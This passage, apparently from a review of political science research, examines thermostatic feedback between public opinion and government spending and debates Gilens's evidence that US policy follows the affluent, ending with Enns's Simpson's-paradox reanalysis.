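The three countries ranked roughly as expected in how much their publics reacted to spending. In the United States, an extra $10 billion of defence spending, or about 3%, lowered net support by 2.1 points. In Britain, an extra £1 billion lowered it by 15 points, and Soroka and Wlezien judge that the British reacted more strongly than Americans even after allowing for the size of the budgets. The British also reacted separately to spending on health and on education, whereas Americans reacted to education and the environment only as part of overall social spending. Canadians reacted reliably to spending in a particular area only for welfare and the environment. The estimates for Canadian defence were positive in one version of the model and negative in another, and neither was precise.

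The American government responded to opinion in every spending area except big cities. In Britain, the response was clear only for defence and health when the researchers examined each area separately, but it was strong for domestic spending as a whole. British ministers seem to have met a general demand for more spending sometimes through health and sometimes through education or transport. The Canadian government responded on welfare and health.

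To compare the countries overall, Soroka and Wlezien multiplied the two coefficients for domestic spending. The first is in points of net support per billion spent and the second in billions per point, so the units cancel. The product is the share of a shift in demand that the system corrects each year, which was one half in the imaginary example.

| | United States | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
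| Change in net support per extra billion spent (b) | −0.219 | −2.214 | −0.327 |
| Extra billions spent per point of net support (g) | 1.395 | 0.133 | 0.282 |
| Share of a shift corrected each year | 31% | 29% | 9% |
| Years until half the shift is gone | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The first two rows use each country's own currency, so only the last two can be compared across countries. Soroka and Wlezien suggest that Britain benefits from having one main level of government and the United States from having a separate legislature, while Canada has neither advantage.

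This explanation fits the results, but the researchers acknowledge that three countries are too few to establish it. The Canadian series also have at most 18 annual observations, so some of the reactions that seem to be missing may have gone undetected. The calculations differ between countries too. The equations for the public include the previous year's net support in the United States and Canada but not in Britain, so the American and Canadian coefficients capture only the first year of the reaction. The researchers included public debt as a cause of spending in Britain and Canada but dropped it for the United States, because it was closely tied to party control and seemed, implausibly, to raise domestic spending. With debt included, the American government's response to opinion on defence almost vanished when they measured money actually spent, but remained strong when they measured appropriations.

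Soroka and Wlezien also expected both reactions to be stronger on salient issues, those that matter most to voters. People hear more about these issues, and politicians risk losing more votes over them. In the United States, the areas where the public noticed spending were largely the ones where the government followed opinion. But the comparison doesn't separately measure how much voters cared about each area, so it doesn't test whether salience is the reason.

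### When the party in power matters more than opinion

The calculation of how quickly each country corrects a shift leaves out changes of government. McGann, Dellepiane-Avellaneda and Bartle (2022), in *Dynamics of public opinion and policy response under proportional and plurality elections*, found that this omission matters a great deal in Britain. They compared Britain from 1970 to 2015 with the Netherlands from 1975 to 2015, using non-defence government spending as a share of the economy.

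The public behaved like a thermostat in both countries. When spending rose by one percentage point of GDP, opinion moved against further spending by 0.23 standard deviations in Britain and 0.08 in the Netherlands (a standard deviation is the typical distance between one year's opinion and the average).

When British opinion was at its average, spending fell by about 0.9 points of GDP a year under Conservative governments and rose by about 0.6 under Labour. A shift in opinion of one standard deviation towards more spending added only 0.44 points in total over four years. By these estimates, a Conservative government would keep cutting until opinion was two standard deviations to the left of average, which McGann and colleagues say is roughly what happened by the 1990s.

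Voters could have stopped this by changing the government, but they cared more about competence. A one-standard-deviation move to the left in opinion improved Labour's lead over the Conservatives by 1.9 percentage points. A shift of less than two points in views of which party was more competent was enough to cancel that. So British policy could move away for years from what the public wanted, until the governing party lost its reputation for competence and its successor overshot in the other direction.

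In the Netherlands, where parties share power in coalitions, the prime minister's party made little difference. The same move in opinion changed spending by 0.96 points over four years, about twice the British figure. Most of the change came in the third year, a delay McGann and colleagues attribute to slow negotiations between parties, unions and employers. Comparing Dutch opinion only with the next year's budget would therefore miss most of the response.

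Like Soroka and Wlezien, McGann and colleagues find that British spending responds to opinion, so these results don't contradict that finding. But policy can respond to opinion and still move the wrong way for a decade if something else affects it more.

In *The Public as Thermostat 2.0*, Van Hauwaert and Romero-Vidal also applied the model to opinion on redistribution in seven West European countries. They found that the public and policy responded to each other, but differently for people with lower and higher incomes.

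### Why preferences in different areas move together

When Americans want more spending on health, they usually want more on welfare, education and the environment too. In *What moves (spending) mood?*, Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025) found that slightly more than half of the variation in net support for spending in these areas between 1973 and 2019 was shared by all four.

Several explanations are possible. People might want more of everything when the economy grows. Budgets in the four areas might rise and fall together, with people reacting to each budget separately. People might instead react to social spending as a whole, as Wlezien found in 1995. Or they might assume that spending goes up under Democratic presidents and down under Republicans.

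Van Hauwaert and colleagues found evidence for all of these except separate reactions to each budget, though opinion on welfare may have reacted partly to welfare spending itself. Support for more spending rose with GDP. An extra $100 billion of total social spending lowered net support by about 2.4 points in the first year. Net support was also about three points lower under a Democratic president. Accounting for this reduced the effect of spending only slightly, to 2.1 points. But opinion on education showed no reliable reaction to spending, the economy or the president's party.

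The estimated effect of spending depends heavily on including GDP, which stands in for the public's preferred level of spending. When the researchers left GDP out, the estimate went from negative to slightly positive, as though spending made people want more of it. The thermostatic model can explain this change. GDP and social spending rose almost in step, so if people want more public services as they get richer, the preferred level rose alongside actual spending and concealed the public's reaction to it. But the evidence for feedback on social spending then depends on how well GDP tracks the preferred level. The evidence on defence is safer because Wlezien found the same pattern without using a stand-in.

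### How much the public has to know

In *Degrees of Democracy* (2009), Soroka and Wlezien argue that the thermostatic model can hold as long as a sizeable part of the public notices when policy changes, even though few people could say whether health appropriations went up last year. Wlezien's earlier results are consistent with this, since better-educated Americans reacted more to social spending than others did, while people at all levels of education reacted to defence spending.

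Coggins and colleagues think people need to know even less, because they infer the rest from which party holds the White House. Barack Obama's health reform resembled a plan that the Republican Mitt Romney had introduced in Massachusetts, but the public saw it as liberal because a Democratic president proposed it and Democrats passed it.

They show with a simple model that this would be enough to make opinion cycle. Suppose voters are spread along a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right), with a third below 30, a third between 30 and 70, and a third above 70. Democratic policy is at 30 and Republican policy is at 70. Under a Democratic president, only the left third want government to do more. Under a Republican, the middle third join them. Support for more government therefore moves between 33% and 67% as the parties alternate, though nobody's preferred level has changed.

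To test this idea, Coggins and colleagues measured whether opinion on each issue tended to move away from the president's party. It did on 20 of 21 issues on which the parties regularly disagree, such as taxes, health and defence, and about half of these shifts were statistically significant. The count overstates the evidence somewhat, because several of the issues overlap and all of them cover the same presidencies. On ten other issues, including education, Social Security, crime and space, opinion showed no statistically significant movement away from the president's party.

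This test can't separate a reaction to the president's party from a reaction to what the president does, since either would push opinion in the same direction. Studies that measure spending directly can distinguish the two reactions. Wlezien found in 1995 that the president's party did not account for the reaction to appropriations, and Van Hauwaert and colleagues found separate effects of spending and party, so Americans probably react to both.

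How well feedback shows that democracy is working depends on whether people react to budgets or to the president's party. A reaction to budgets shows that people have some idea of what the government is doing, but if they react to the president's party, opinion would keep cycling even if changes of president no longer changed policy.

### Issues on which the thermostat fails

Wlezien himself found no reliable feedback on crime, foreign aid or space exploration. He thinks Americans care less about these issues than about defence and social programmes, so they learn less about government decisions on them. Coggins and colleagues object that crime and Social Security are important to voters and still show no feedback. They think this is because the parties have not consistently taken opposite sides on those two issues.

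Equality is a harder case for the model, because opinion and policy moved in the same direction. Public support for equal rights for black Americans rose by about 0.35 points a year between 1947 and 2010. The yearly rise was about 0.44 points for women's equal rights between 1973 and 2008, and 0.68 for gay people's between 1978 and 2010. Government also did more to support equality over these decades, but the public did not respond by wanting it to do less.

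Part of the change came from younger generations replacing older ones. In surveys from 1972 to 2008, 21% of the oldest group, born in the 19th century, fully supported an equal role for women, compared with 70% of the youngest group. But people also changed their minds as they got older. Within each generation, support rose by about 0.6 points a year. In the thermostatic model, this means the public's preferred level of policy was itself rising.

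The wording of the questions may produce this result. A question about whether women should have an equal role measures something close to the level of equality people prefer, which has no reason to change when policy does. Coggins and colleagues reply that many of their equality questions are about whether government should do more or less, and that opinion on space and aid to cities doesn't cycle even though those questions are about more or less spending. This reply is reasonable for racial equality, where many questions concern spending and there are some signs of feedback beneath the trend, but weaker for gay rights, where most of the questions are about equality itself.

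### The unknown neutral point

Nobody knows which value of net support means that the public is getting what it wants. That value would be zero if net support measured R exactly. Between 1976 and 1999, American net support averaged +57 for health and −32 for welfare. Taken literally, these averages mean that Americans wanted much more spending on health and much less on welfare for more than two decades.

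The wording of the questions makes this reading doubtful. They don't mention taxes or cuts elsewhere, so respondents can say "too little" without having to accept either. People also answer quite differently when a question refers to "assistance to the poor" instead of "welfare". Over the same period, annual federal health spending ranged from $37 billion to $136 billion after inflation, yet net support for more spending never fell below +47. The preferred level may have risen as quickly as spending, or many people may say that a country spends too little on health almost regardless of what it spends.

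A constant bias like this doesn't affect the estimates of feedback or responsiveness. If the wording always adds 50 points to net support for health, the intercept absorbs them and b and g stay the same. But the bias does prevent researchers from using net support to measure congruence. The index that McGann and colleagues use has the same limitation, because they set its average to zero. Their "neutral" British public is one with average opinions for the period, and it may have wanted higher spending all along.

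Without knowing the neutral point, a researcher also can't tell what a flat series of survey results means. Demand for more would be flat if the government met every new demand promptly, but it would also be flat if the government always kept policy 20 units below what the public wanted.

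## The case that policy follows the affluent and organised interests

Research on policy mood and most research on thermostatic feedback treat the public as a single actor. In *Affluence and Influence*, Gilens (2012) asks whose opinions count. He concludes that the American government responds far more to people with high incomes than to anyone else. Under most circumstances, he argues, the preferences of the great majority have essentially no effect on which policies the government adopts.

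He had made a similar argument in a 2005 article, and other political scientists had reached related conclusions. Enns and Wlezien cite Bartels, who found that US senators' votes best matched the ideology of high-income citizens, and Lawrence Jacobs and Benjamin Page, who found that business leaders had more influence over foreign policy than the general public did.

Gilens studied proposals one at a time because a broad index such as policy mood would hide differences of opinion between affluent Americans and others. The affluent tend to be more conservative on economic policy but more liberal on abortion, gay rights and foreign aid, so the differences cancel out when researchers combine these issues.

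### How the data were built

Gilens and his assistants collected questions from national surveys conducted between 1981 and 2002 that asked whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy, such as raising the minimum wage or sending troops to Bosnia. They left out constitutional amendments, matters for the Supreme Court and cases with an unclear outcome, which left 1,779 proposals. They searched news reports, government data and academic papers to see whether the government made each change within four years.

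In *Public Opinion and Democratic Responsiveness*, an early report on the project, Gilens explains that when a proposal named a figure, a change counted as adopted if it went at least 80% of the way. If a survey asked about raising the minimum wage from $5 to $6, for example, a rise of 80 cents would count, but a rise of 50 cents would be only a partial change.

Pollsters group respondents into income brackets, which differ between surveys, so Gilens converted the brackets into percentiles. If 10% of respondents are in the lowest bracket and 30% in the next, the first bracket covers percentiles 0 to 10 and the second covers 10 to 40. He placed each bracket at its midpoint, here 5 and 25, and fitted a curve relating support to income. He used the curve to estimate support among the poor (the 10th percentile), people in the middle (the 50th) and the affluent (the 90th). For 451 questions that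 used identical brackets, his estimates differed from the actual answers in each bracket by about two percentage points on average.

### When rich and poor disagree

Gilens relates support to adoption with a logistic equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(s / (1 − s))

Here p is a proposal's chance of adoption, s is the share of an income group that favours it, and b is the slope. The logarithms keep p between 0 and 1. They also give more weight to changes in support near the extremes, so a rise from 80% to 90% counts twice as much as a rise from 50% to 60%. This fits the data, in which modest differences in support hardly matter when opinion is evenly divided.

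Across all 1,779 proposals, the slope is 0.31 for the poor, 0.37 for the middle and 0.49 for the affluent. These slopes are fairly similar because the groups often want the same things. In *Economic Inequality and Political Power (Part 1 of 3)* (2012), a summary for the political science blog The Monkey Cage, Gilens reports that preferences differed little by income on about half the proposals. For instance, both rich and poor people supported work requirements and job training for people on welfare.

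Gilens therefore sorted the proposals by the preference gap between the poor and the affluent, and estimated the slopes again.

| Preference gap between poor and affluent | Proposals | Slope for the poor | Slope for the affluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 points | 600 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 5 to 10 points | 456 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| More than 10 points | 723 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

The slope for the affluent falls only a little as the gap widens, while the slope for the poor falls almost to zero. Using the bottom row in the equation, a proposal's chance of adoption rises from about 20% to 47% when support among the affluent goes from 20% to 80%. The same change among the poor raises the chance from 34% to 35%.

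People in the middle did no better. On the 322 proposals where they differed from the affluent by more than ten points, the slope was −0.01 for the middle and 0.47 for the affluent. With so few proposals the estimates are less precise, and the slope for the middle could plausibly be as high as about 0.26. Having the poor on their side didn't seem to help them either. On the 192 proposals where the poor and the middle roughly agreed with each other and disagreed with the affluent, Gilens found slopes of 0.03 for the poor, 0.06 for the middle and 0.54 for the affluent.

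Gilens expects that if policy gave equal weight to everyone's preferences, the minimum wage would be higher, taxes would be more progressive and companies would be more strictly regulated. He also expects that trade policy would be more protectionist, foreign aid would be lower, and policies on abortion and gay rights would be more conservative, so the influence of the affluent does not always move policy to the right.

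He also considered whether politicians might be persuading the affluent instead of following them. People with more education pay more attention to politics, so if persuasion explained the pattern, education should matter more than income. He found that income mattered more. Among the least educated, the slope rose from 0.13 at the 10th income percentile to 0.41 at the 90th. Among the poor, it rose only from 0.13 at the 10th education percentile to 0.27 at the 90th. This counts against persuasion as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule out events that affect both affluent people and politicians.

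### When the gap in responsiveness narrowed

The advantage of the affluent varied by president. Gilens added surveys from 1964 to 1968 and from 2005 to 2006, and looked at proposals on which the poor and affluent differed by more than ten points. Under Lyndon Johnson, policy responded to neither group. Under Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton, it responded to the affluent but not to the poor. Under George W. Bush, it responded strongly to both, with a slope of 0.79 for the poor and 1.11 for the affluent.

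Almost all of the responsiveness under Bush came early in his presidency. Across all proposals, the slope for the poor fell from 0.91 in 2001 and 2002 to 0.09 in 2005 and 2006, and the slope for the affluent fell from 1.01 to 0.23. The attacks of September 2001 do not fully account for the early figures, because the slopes for 2001 and 2002 were still above 0.5 for every income group when Gilens left out defence and terrorism.

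He thinks competition between the parties is part of the explanation. The majority party led by an average of two seats in the Senate during Bush's first term, compared with 32 under Johnson. A party with a large majority can pursue its own agenda, while a party that might soon lose power has to please voters. Consistent with this, policy responded more to every income group in presidential election years, and the increase was largest for the poor. But the analysis covers only five presidents, who differed in many ways besides the size of their party's majority.

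These slopes also don't show that the government did more of what people wanted. After controlling for changes of party in the White House, Gilens found steeper slopes for middle-income and affluent people in years when Congress and the president adopted few proposals. Gridlock blocks unpopular proposals more effectively than popular ones, so it strengthens the link between support and adoption even though many popular proposals also fail.

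### The index of interest groups

Organised interests might explain why the affluent seem to get their way, if lobbyists want the same things as affluent people. To test this, Gilens recorded where 43 lobbies and industries stood on each proposal. Of these, 33 were organisations that had appeared on *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful lobbies, and the other ten were industries that spent heavily on lobbying. He combined their positions into an index:

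Alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

F is the number of groups strongly in favour plus half the number somewhat in favour, and O is the same count for opponents. If six groups are strongly in favour and none is opposed, the index is ln(7), or about 1.95. The logarithms make each additional group count for less. With no opponents, the first strong supporter adds 0.69 to the index and the eleventh adds 0.09.

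The index leaves out thousands of smaller groups and doesn't measure how hard anyone lobbied. But a similar count of powerful groups correlated at 0.73 with a much more detailed measure of lobbying resources that other researchers had compiled for 98 issues.

The groups on the list opposed change more often than they favoured it. A third of the proposals drew only opposition from these groups, and a fifth drew only support. The rest had groups on both sides or on neither.

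Interest groups' positions did not closely follow the preferences of the affluent. Unions usually sided with the poor, and the United Auto Workers' positions correlated at 0.53 with the preferences of the poor and 0.24 with those of the affluent. The National Association of Manufacturers tended to disagree with both the poor and the affluent. Affluent people generally want less government spending, whereas companies often lobby for spending they profit from. For example, defence contractors want weapons programmes and hospitals want health spending.

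Interest groups don't explain the advantage of the affluent. On the 723 proposals that most divided rich and poor, adding an index of interest groups' positions changed the slope for the affluent from 0.46 to 0.48 and the slope for the poor from 0.02 to 0.01. Gilens concludes that interest groups influence policy separately from the affluent. A proposal's estimated chance of adoption is 10% when the affluent and the groups both strongly oppose it and 75% when both strongly favour it.

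Organised interests sometimes help the poor. Policy favoured the affluent least on social welfare issues such as Social Security and Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Gilens thinks this is because people on lower incomes wanted much the same as the teachers' unions, the health care industry and the AARP, which lobbies for older people.

### Correcting for errors in the surveys

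All the slopes so far come from equations that each contain only one income group. Estimating each group's separate influence requires putting the groups in the same equation. When Gilens first tried this, the slope for the poor turned negative. Taken literally, this would mean that support from the poor makes a proposal less likely to pass.

He suspected that the same errors affected each group's answers. In 1983, for example, one survey question asked about making it a criminal offence for companies to violate people's privacy, and another asked about laws that could put such companies out of business. Wording like this can shift the answers of rich and poor alike. Suppose policy depends only on what the affluent really want, and two proposals have the same measured support among the affluent, but one has much higher support among the poor. That higher support may be a sign that the question's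 wording inflated everyone's answers. The affluent's real support for that proposal would then be lower than for the other, and so would its chance of passing. As a result, the equation would give the poor a negative slope and exaggerate the slope for the affluent.

Gilens estimated the size of this error from 387 questions that asked about the same proposal as another question in the same year. He measured the covariance between two income groups' answers, or how closely they varied together, first using both groups' answers to the same version of a question, and then using one group's answers to one version and the other group's answers to another. The first figure was larger. The two would be equal on average if the groups' errors were unrelated, so he attributed the difference to shared error. For the middle-income and affluent groups, this difference was 17% of the covariance.

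He then subtracted the shared error and estimated the equation again.

| | Poor | Middle | Affluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope before the correction | −0.21 | −0.33 | 1.01 |
| Slope after the correction | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

After the correction, neither the slope for the poor nor the slope for the middle is statistically distinguishable from zero. The slope for the affluent is about the same as when they are the only group in the equation. These results depend heavily on the correction, which halves the estimate for the affluent and changes the sign for the middle. The correction assumes that questions with a duplicate version contain about as much shared error as the other questions.

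### Average citizens, the affluent and interest groups together

In 2014, Gilens and Page put average citizens, the affluent and interest groups into one model, again correcting for measurement error. They used people at the 50th income percentile to represent average citizens. Each of the three strongly predicted policy on its own. In the combined model, the affluent and interest groups still strongly predicted policy, but the estimate for average citizens dropped almost to zero.

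They then calculated how the chance of adoption changes when one actor's position changes and the other two are neutral:

- It stays near 0.3 whether a small minority or a large majority of average citizens favours the proposal.
- It rises from 18% to 45% when support among the affluent goes from one in five to four in five.
- It rises from 0.16 to 0.47 when interest groups go from strongly opposed to strongly in favour.

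The model's R-squared is .074, which means that the three actors together explain 7.4% of the variation in whether proposals passed. The figure is low partly because the outcome can only be yes or no. Suppose half of all proposals had an 18% chance of passing and the other half had a 45% chance. Knowing which half a proposal was in would explain only about 8% of the variation, although proposals in the second half would pass two and a half times as often. The low R-squared is therefore compatible with the affluent having substantial influence, but the model is bad at predicting whether a particular proposal will pass. Gilens and Page say this may be partly because their measures are imperfect, but that policy may also depend on causes outside the model.

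Bashir (2015) questioned the article's inferences. Gilens replied in *Simulating representation*, addressing the concern that the estimates might be unstable because average and affluent citizens hold such similar opinions. He recalculated the margins of error by drawing 2,000 random samples from the data, and the margins hardly changed. This supports the stated precision of the estimates, but it can't show whether the model includes the right variables or corrects for the right amount of error.

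Gilens and Page also divided the interest groups into business groups and mass-based groups, such as unions and the AARP. The estimated effect of the business groups was nearly twice as large. Each business group seemed to have about as much influence as each mass-based group, but roughly twice as many business groups took part in the average issue. On the whole, interest groups didn't represent average citizens. The positions of mass-based groups were only weakly correlated with what average citizens wanted (0.12), and those of business groups were slightly negatively correlated (−0.10).

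### Why they call the earlier findings largely spurious

Gilens and Page accept that policy often matches public opinion and moves with policy mood, but they dispute that the public's preferences cause these patterns. They object that studies such as *The Macro Polity* left out wealthy people and interest groups. In their own data, average citizens appear to have influence until the model includes both. They conclude that the earlier findings, if taken as evidence of causation, are largely or wholly spurious.

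On this view, when average citizens get what they want, it is mostly because they happen to agree with the affluent, which is known as coincidental representation. They tend to lose when they disagree with the affluent, and the disagreements cover important matters such as taxes, trade and the regulation of companies.

This is a good reason to doubt that the link between mood and policy proves that the public has influence. It doesn't show how much of that link is spurious, because Gilens and Page study why some proposals pass and others fail, while Stimson and his colleagues study why policy is more liberal in some periods than in others. To test the mood result directly, researchers would need a separate mood series for each income group, and the series would have to diverge often enough for researchers to tell which one policy follows.

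### Affluent people and the truly wealthy

The "affluent" in this research are people at the 90th percentile of household income, which was about $135,000 in 2010, so they are not especially rich. Gilens would have liked to study the top 1% or 0.1%, but ordinary surveys reach too few of them.

Gilens and Page use the affluent as a stand-in for the wealthy, which they think leads them to underestimate the influence of the wealthy. They reason that a poor measure of what wealthy people want will generally show a weaker link to policy than a good one would. They also expect the wealthy to differ from average citizens in the same direction as the affluent do, but by more. As evidence, they cite 13 policy questions from a 2011 survey, on which the preferences of the top 2% of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10% and at 0.69 with those of the average respondent.

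Thirteen questions are little evidence, and some critics deny that the affluent can stand in for the very rich. The argument also assumes that the influence belongs to the wealthy, but Gilens and Page admit that it might belong to the affluent, who are less rich but far more numerous.

### Evidence from other countries

If the cost of American election campaigns explains the advantage of the affluent, that advantage should be smaller in countries where elections are cheaper and publicly funded. Researchers have repeated Gilens's analysis in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, and pooled their data, which cover 1,958 proposals, the earliest from 1960. They counted a proposal as adopted if the government made the change within two years.

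The pooled results closely resemble the American ones. On proposals where support among the poor and the affluent differed by at least ten points, each ten-point rise in support among the affluent was associated with a 5.6-point rise in the chance of adoption. The estimate for the poor was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Middle-income people also seemed to have no influence when they clearly disagreed with the affluent.

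The researchers then held middle-income support constant and examined proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did. For every ten points of difference in support, the chance of adoption rose by 9.5 points in Germany, 6.5 in the Netherlands, 4.9 in Norway and 4.3 in Sweden. These figures are not a reliable way to rank the countries, because the surveys differ. The German questions came from commercial pollsters, who may be more likely to ask about changes that politicians are already discussing. Of the German proposals, 57% passed within two years, compared with 13% of the Swedish ones.

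These countries have cheaper campaigns, higher turnout and stronger unions than the United States, so expensive campaigns, low turnout or weak unions cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers think it may matter more that most legislators, in Europe as in America, are university-educated professionals with high incomes, but they did not test this.

The party in power made some difference. In Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden taken together, the affluent had less of an advantage under left-wing governments, and in Sweden such governments responded about equally to the middle and the affluent. In Norway, the affluent had an advantage only under left-wing governments. But on economic and welfare issues alone, the affluent in Norway had no statistically significant advantage. Across the four countries, left-wing governments favoured the affluent less than right-wing governments did on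 these issues before 1998, but about as much afterwards.

Even countries with generous welfare states show this pattern. This is possible because the method measures responses to proposed changes, not how well existing policy suits each group. A country could have built its welfare state decades ago, when people on lower incomes had more influence, and now change it only when the affluent agree.

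Other researchers find that the middle class has considerable influence over redistribution. In one analysis, it appeared far more influential when they measured how much spending people preferred rather than whether people wanted more or less. They also studied taxes and public spending in 18 rich democracies since the 1970s. In most of them, middle-class incomes after taxes and benefits had kept up with economic growth, and the rich paid as much into the welfare state, net of what they received, as before. The United States was a partial exception because middle incomes grew more slowly than average.

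The evidence on taxes and spending shows who benefits from policy, not who influences it. Bartels makes a similar objection to these researchers' work on opinion, which he thinks relies too much on simple associations between one group's preferences and policy. The researchers reply that groups' preferences are so similar that small mistakes in a model with several groups can badly distort the results. They also reply that the middle class still appears influential in the model Bartels prefers.

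## The case that the income data cannot show whose opinion counts

People at different incomes want such similar things that it may be impossible to tell from Gilens's data whose wishes the government follows. Across the 1,779 proposals he studied, support among the affluent correlates at 0.94 with support among people in the middle and at 0.84 with support among the poor. Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that Gilens's way of dealing with this overlap has misled researchers for two decades.

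A correlation of 0.94 between the views of the middle and the affluent means that the proposals one group likes most are nearly always the ones the other likes most. The two groups could still disagree about many proposals. If the affluent were 20 points less supportive of every proposal, for example, the correlation would be 1. The mistaken claim that the groups agree 94% of the time appears in the podcast Strength In Numbers' summary of an interview with Enns.

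### Getting the right policies without influence

In 2015, Enns made the more limited argument that even if policy follows only the affluent, it would not be very different if it followed people with middle incomes instead. This is because two groups can support proposals to different degrees and still rank them in the same order.

Suppose 72% of middle-income people and 60% of affluent people want more money for schools, while 52% and 40%, respectively, want a higher minimum wage. The preference gap is 12 points on both proposals. But a government that acts first on the more popular proposal will choose schools, whichever group it listens to.

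Enns then used Gilens's slope for the affluent to predict the chance of adoption from the preferences of middle-income people. He looked at proposals on which the two groups differed by more than ten points. About two thirds of these predictions fell within the margin of error of the predictions based on affluent preferences. This test is lenient because the original estimate had wide margins of error.

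Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that he had always distinguished a group's influence over policy from how often policy matched its wishes. He also denied that policy matched the wishes of middle-income people closely enough to satisfy them, since the affluent were twice as likely as they were to get policies they strongly favoured. Enns answered that this figure came from only about 5% of the proposals. Giving middle-income people the same success rate on those proposals would have changed about 20 outcomes in more than two decades.

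The two men were mostly answering different questions. Enns's argument may explain why middle-income voters don't revolt, but it doesn't show that they have influence.

### Who wins when the middle and the affluent disagree

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) counted wins and losses instead of estimating slopes. Majorities of middle-income and affluent people were on the same side of 1,594 proposals (89.6%) and on opposite sides of the other 185.

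| | Proposals | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle in favour, affluent against | 78 | 20 | 58 |
| Affluent in favour, middle against | 107 | 40 | 67 |

A group wins if it favours a proposal that the government adopts or opposes one that fails. When the affluent and middle-income people disagreed, the affluent won 98 times (53%) and middle-income people won 87 times (47%). Bashir had found the same 47% two years earlier, and pointed out that it contradicts Gilens and Page's statement that average citizens generally lose when they disagree with the affluent.

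But the share of wins is a poor measure of influence. Most proposals fail, so opponents of change usually win, and the middle opposed change more often than the affluent did. The government adopted 60 of the 185 proposals, or 32%. If it had adopted 32% of them regardless of who favoured them, the middle would have won about 98 disputes and the affluent about 87, the reverse of what happened.

The government adopted 37% of the proposals that only the affluent favoured and 26% of those that only middle-income people favoured. This difference, which is on the edge of statistical significance, suggests that the affluent had an advantage but were far from having complete control.

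The affluent sometimes pushed policy to the left as well as to the right. Of the proposals that Branham and colleagues could classify as liberal or conservative, the affluent got 15 conservative and 8 liberal ones adopted over the objections of the middle class. One of the liberal proposals widened access to the abortion pill RU-486. The middle class never got a conservative proposal adopted over the objections of the affluent.

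According to the CPS Blog, Wlezien found that proposals favoured by the poor alone succeeded 18.6% of the time, the lowest rate for any combination of groups. By comparison, Bashir found that proposals succeeded 23% of the time when neither middle-income people nor the affluent favoured them.

Counting majorities ignores how strongly each group supports a proposal. Branham and colleagues found that when majorities of the middle and the affluent agreed, a proposal's chance of adoption was about ten percentage points higher if the affluent supported it more than the middle did. The count also includes some decisions more than once. Bashir notes that at least nine survey questions about the North American Free Trade Agreement appear in the data as separate victories for the affluent, although they concern a single outcome.

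Bashir also tested Gilens and Page's 2014 model on artificial data. He set average citizens' true slope at about 0.4, compared with the model's original estimate of 0.03, and the model still put their slope close to zero in more than 20% of trials. Gilens reran the code and traced this result to two choices Bashir had made in building the data. First, Bashir had generated about 50,000 datasets but kept only 2,500 in which each group's separate link with policy was about as strong as in the real data. Such datasets are rare if average citizens really have that much influence. Second, he had converted a continuous outcome into a yes-or-no one, which reduced all the slopes. Without these two steps, a slope near zero appeared in fewer than 1% of trials, so chance is unlikely to explain the 2014 result.

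### A worked example of Simpson's paradox

Gilens had tried to avoid the overlap by analysing only proposals on which the poor and the affluent differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns argues that this step produced the finding that policy ignores the poor. He attributes this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each part of the data disappears or reverses when a researcher combines the parts.

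Two of four imaginary proposals have more support among the affluent than among the poor, and the other two have more support among the poor.

| Keener group | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 30% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Affluent | 50% | 70% | 0.50 |
| Poor | 50% | 30% | 0.20 |
| Poor | 70% | 50% | 0.30 |

Among policies the affluent support more than the poor do, 20 more points of support among the poor go with a 0.10 higher probability of adoption, a slope of +0.005 per point. The slope is the same among policies the poor support more, and support among the affluent has the same slope in both sets of policies.

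Now fit one straight line to all four proposals:

Slope = sum of (support − average support) × (chance − average chance) / sum of (support − average support)²

Average support is 50% in each group, and the average chance is 0.35. For the poor, the two proposals with 50% support add nothing to the numerator or denominator of the slope. The other two add (−20 × 0.05) + (20 × −0.05), or −2, to the numerator and 400 + 400, or 800, to the denominator, so the slope is −0.0025. The same calculation for the affluent gives 6/800, or +0.0075. A researcher who combined the four proposals would conclude that policy follows the affluent and goes slightly against the poor.

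This happens partly because a proposal is more likely to be adopted when the affluent support it more than the poor do. When 50% of the poor support a proposal, its chance of adoption is 0.50 if support is higher among the affluent and 0.20 if it is lower. The large gaps in support also contribute, because the poor's support tends to be low for proposals that the affluent favor much more. Those proposals are more likely to be adopted, so low support among the poor is associated with adoption.

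The large gaps alone would not favour the affluent. If we remove their advantage by lowering the chances in the top two rows to 0.20 and 0.30, the combined slope is +0.0025 for both groups. Simpson's paradox makes policy look unresponsive to the poor only because proposals that the affluent prefer already have some other advantage.

### Testing for the paradox in Gilens's data

Enns first used simulations to check whether the paradox could be large enough to explain Gilens's results. He generated 1,000 artificial datasets in which support among the poor and the affluent had the same averages, ranges and covariance as in the real data. He gave the two groups equal influence, with a true slope of 0.164 each. He also made proposals more likely to be adopted when the affluent supported them more than the poor did, by the amount he had estimated from the real data.

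He then analysed these datasets as Gilens had, using only proposals with a gap of more than ten points. The median slope was −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as Gilens's 0.02 and 0.46. So Gilens's method can make it look as if the poor have no influence when they have as much as the affluent.

Enns next tried to remove the paradox from the real data by matching. He kept the ten-point gap requirement but dropped proposals until a group's support had the same distribution among the proposals the affluent favored more as among those the poor favored more. Matching on the poor's support left 432 of the 723 proposals. The program chooses at random which surplus proposals to drop, so Enns repeated the procedure 1,000 times and took the median result.

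His third test used all 723 proposals but added a term to Gilens's equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(s / (1 − s)) + d × K

As before, p is the chance that a proposal is adopted, s is a group's support for it and b is the slope on that support. K is 1 if the affluent support the proposal more than the poor do, and 0 if the poor support it more. The new coefficient, d, gives the two kinds of proposal different intercepts, so the difference between them no longer distorts b.

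| | Slope for the poor | Slope for the affluent |
|---|---|---|
| Gilens's method | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| After matching | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| With the added intercept | 0.33 | 0.31 |

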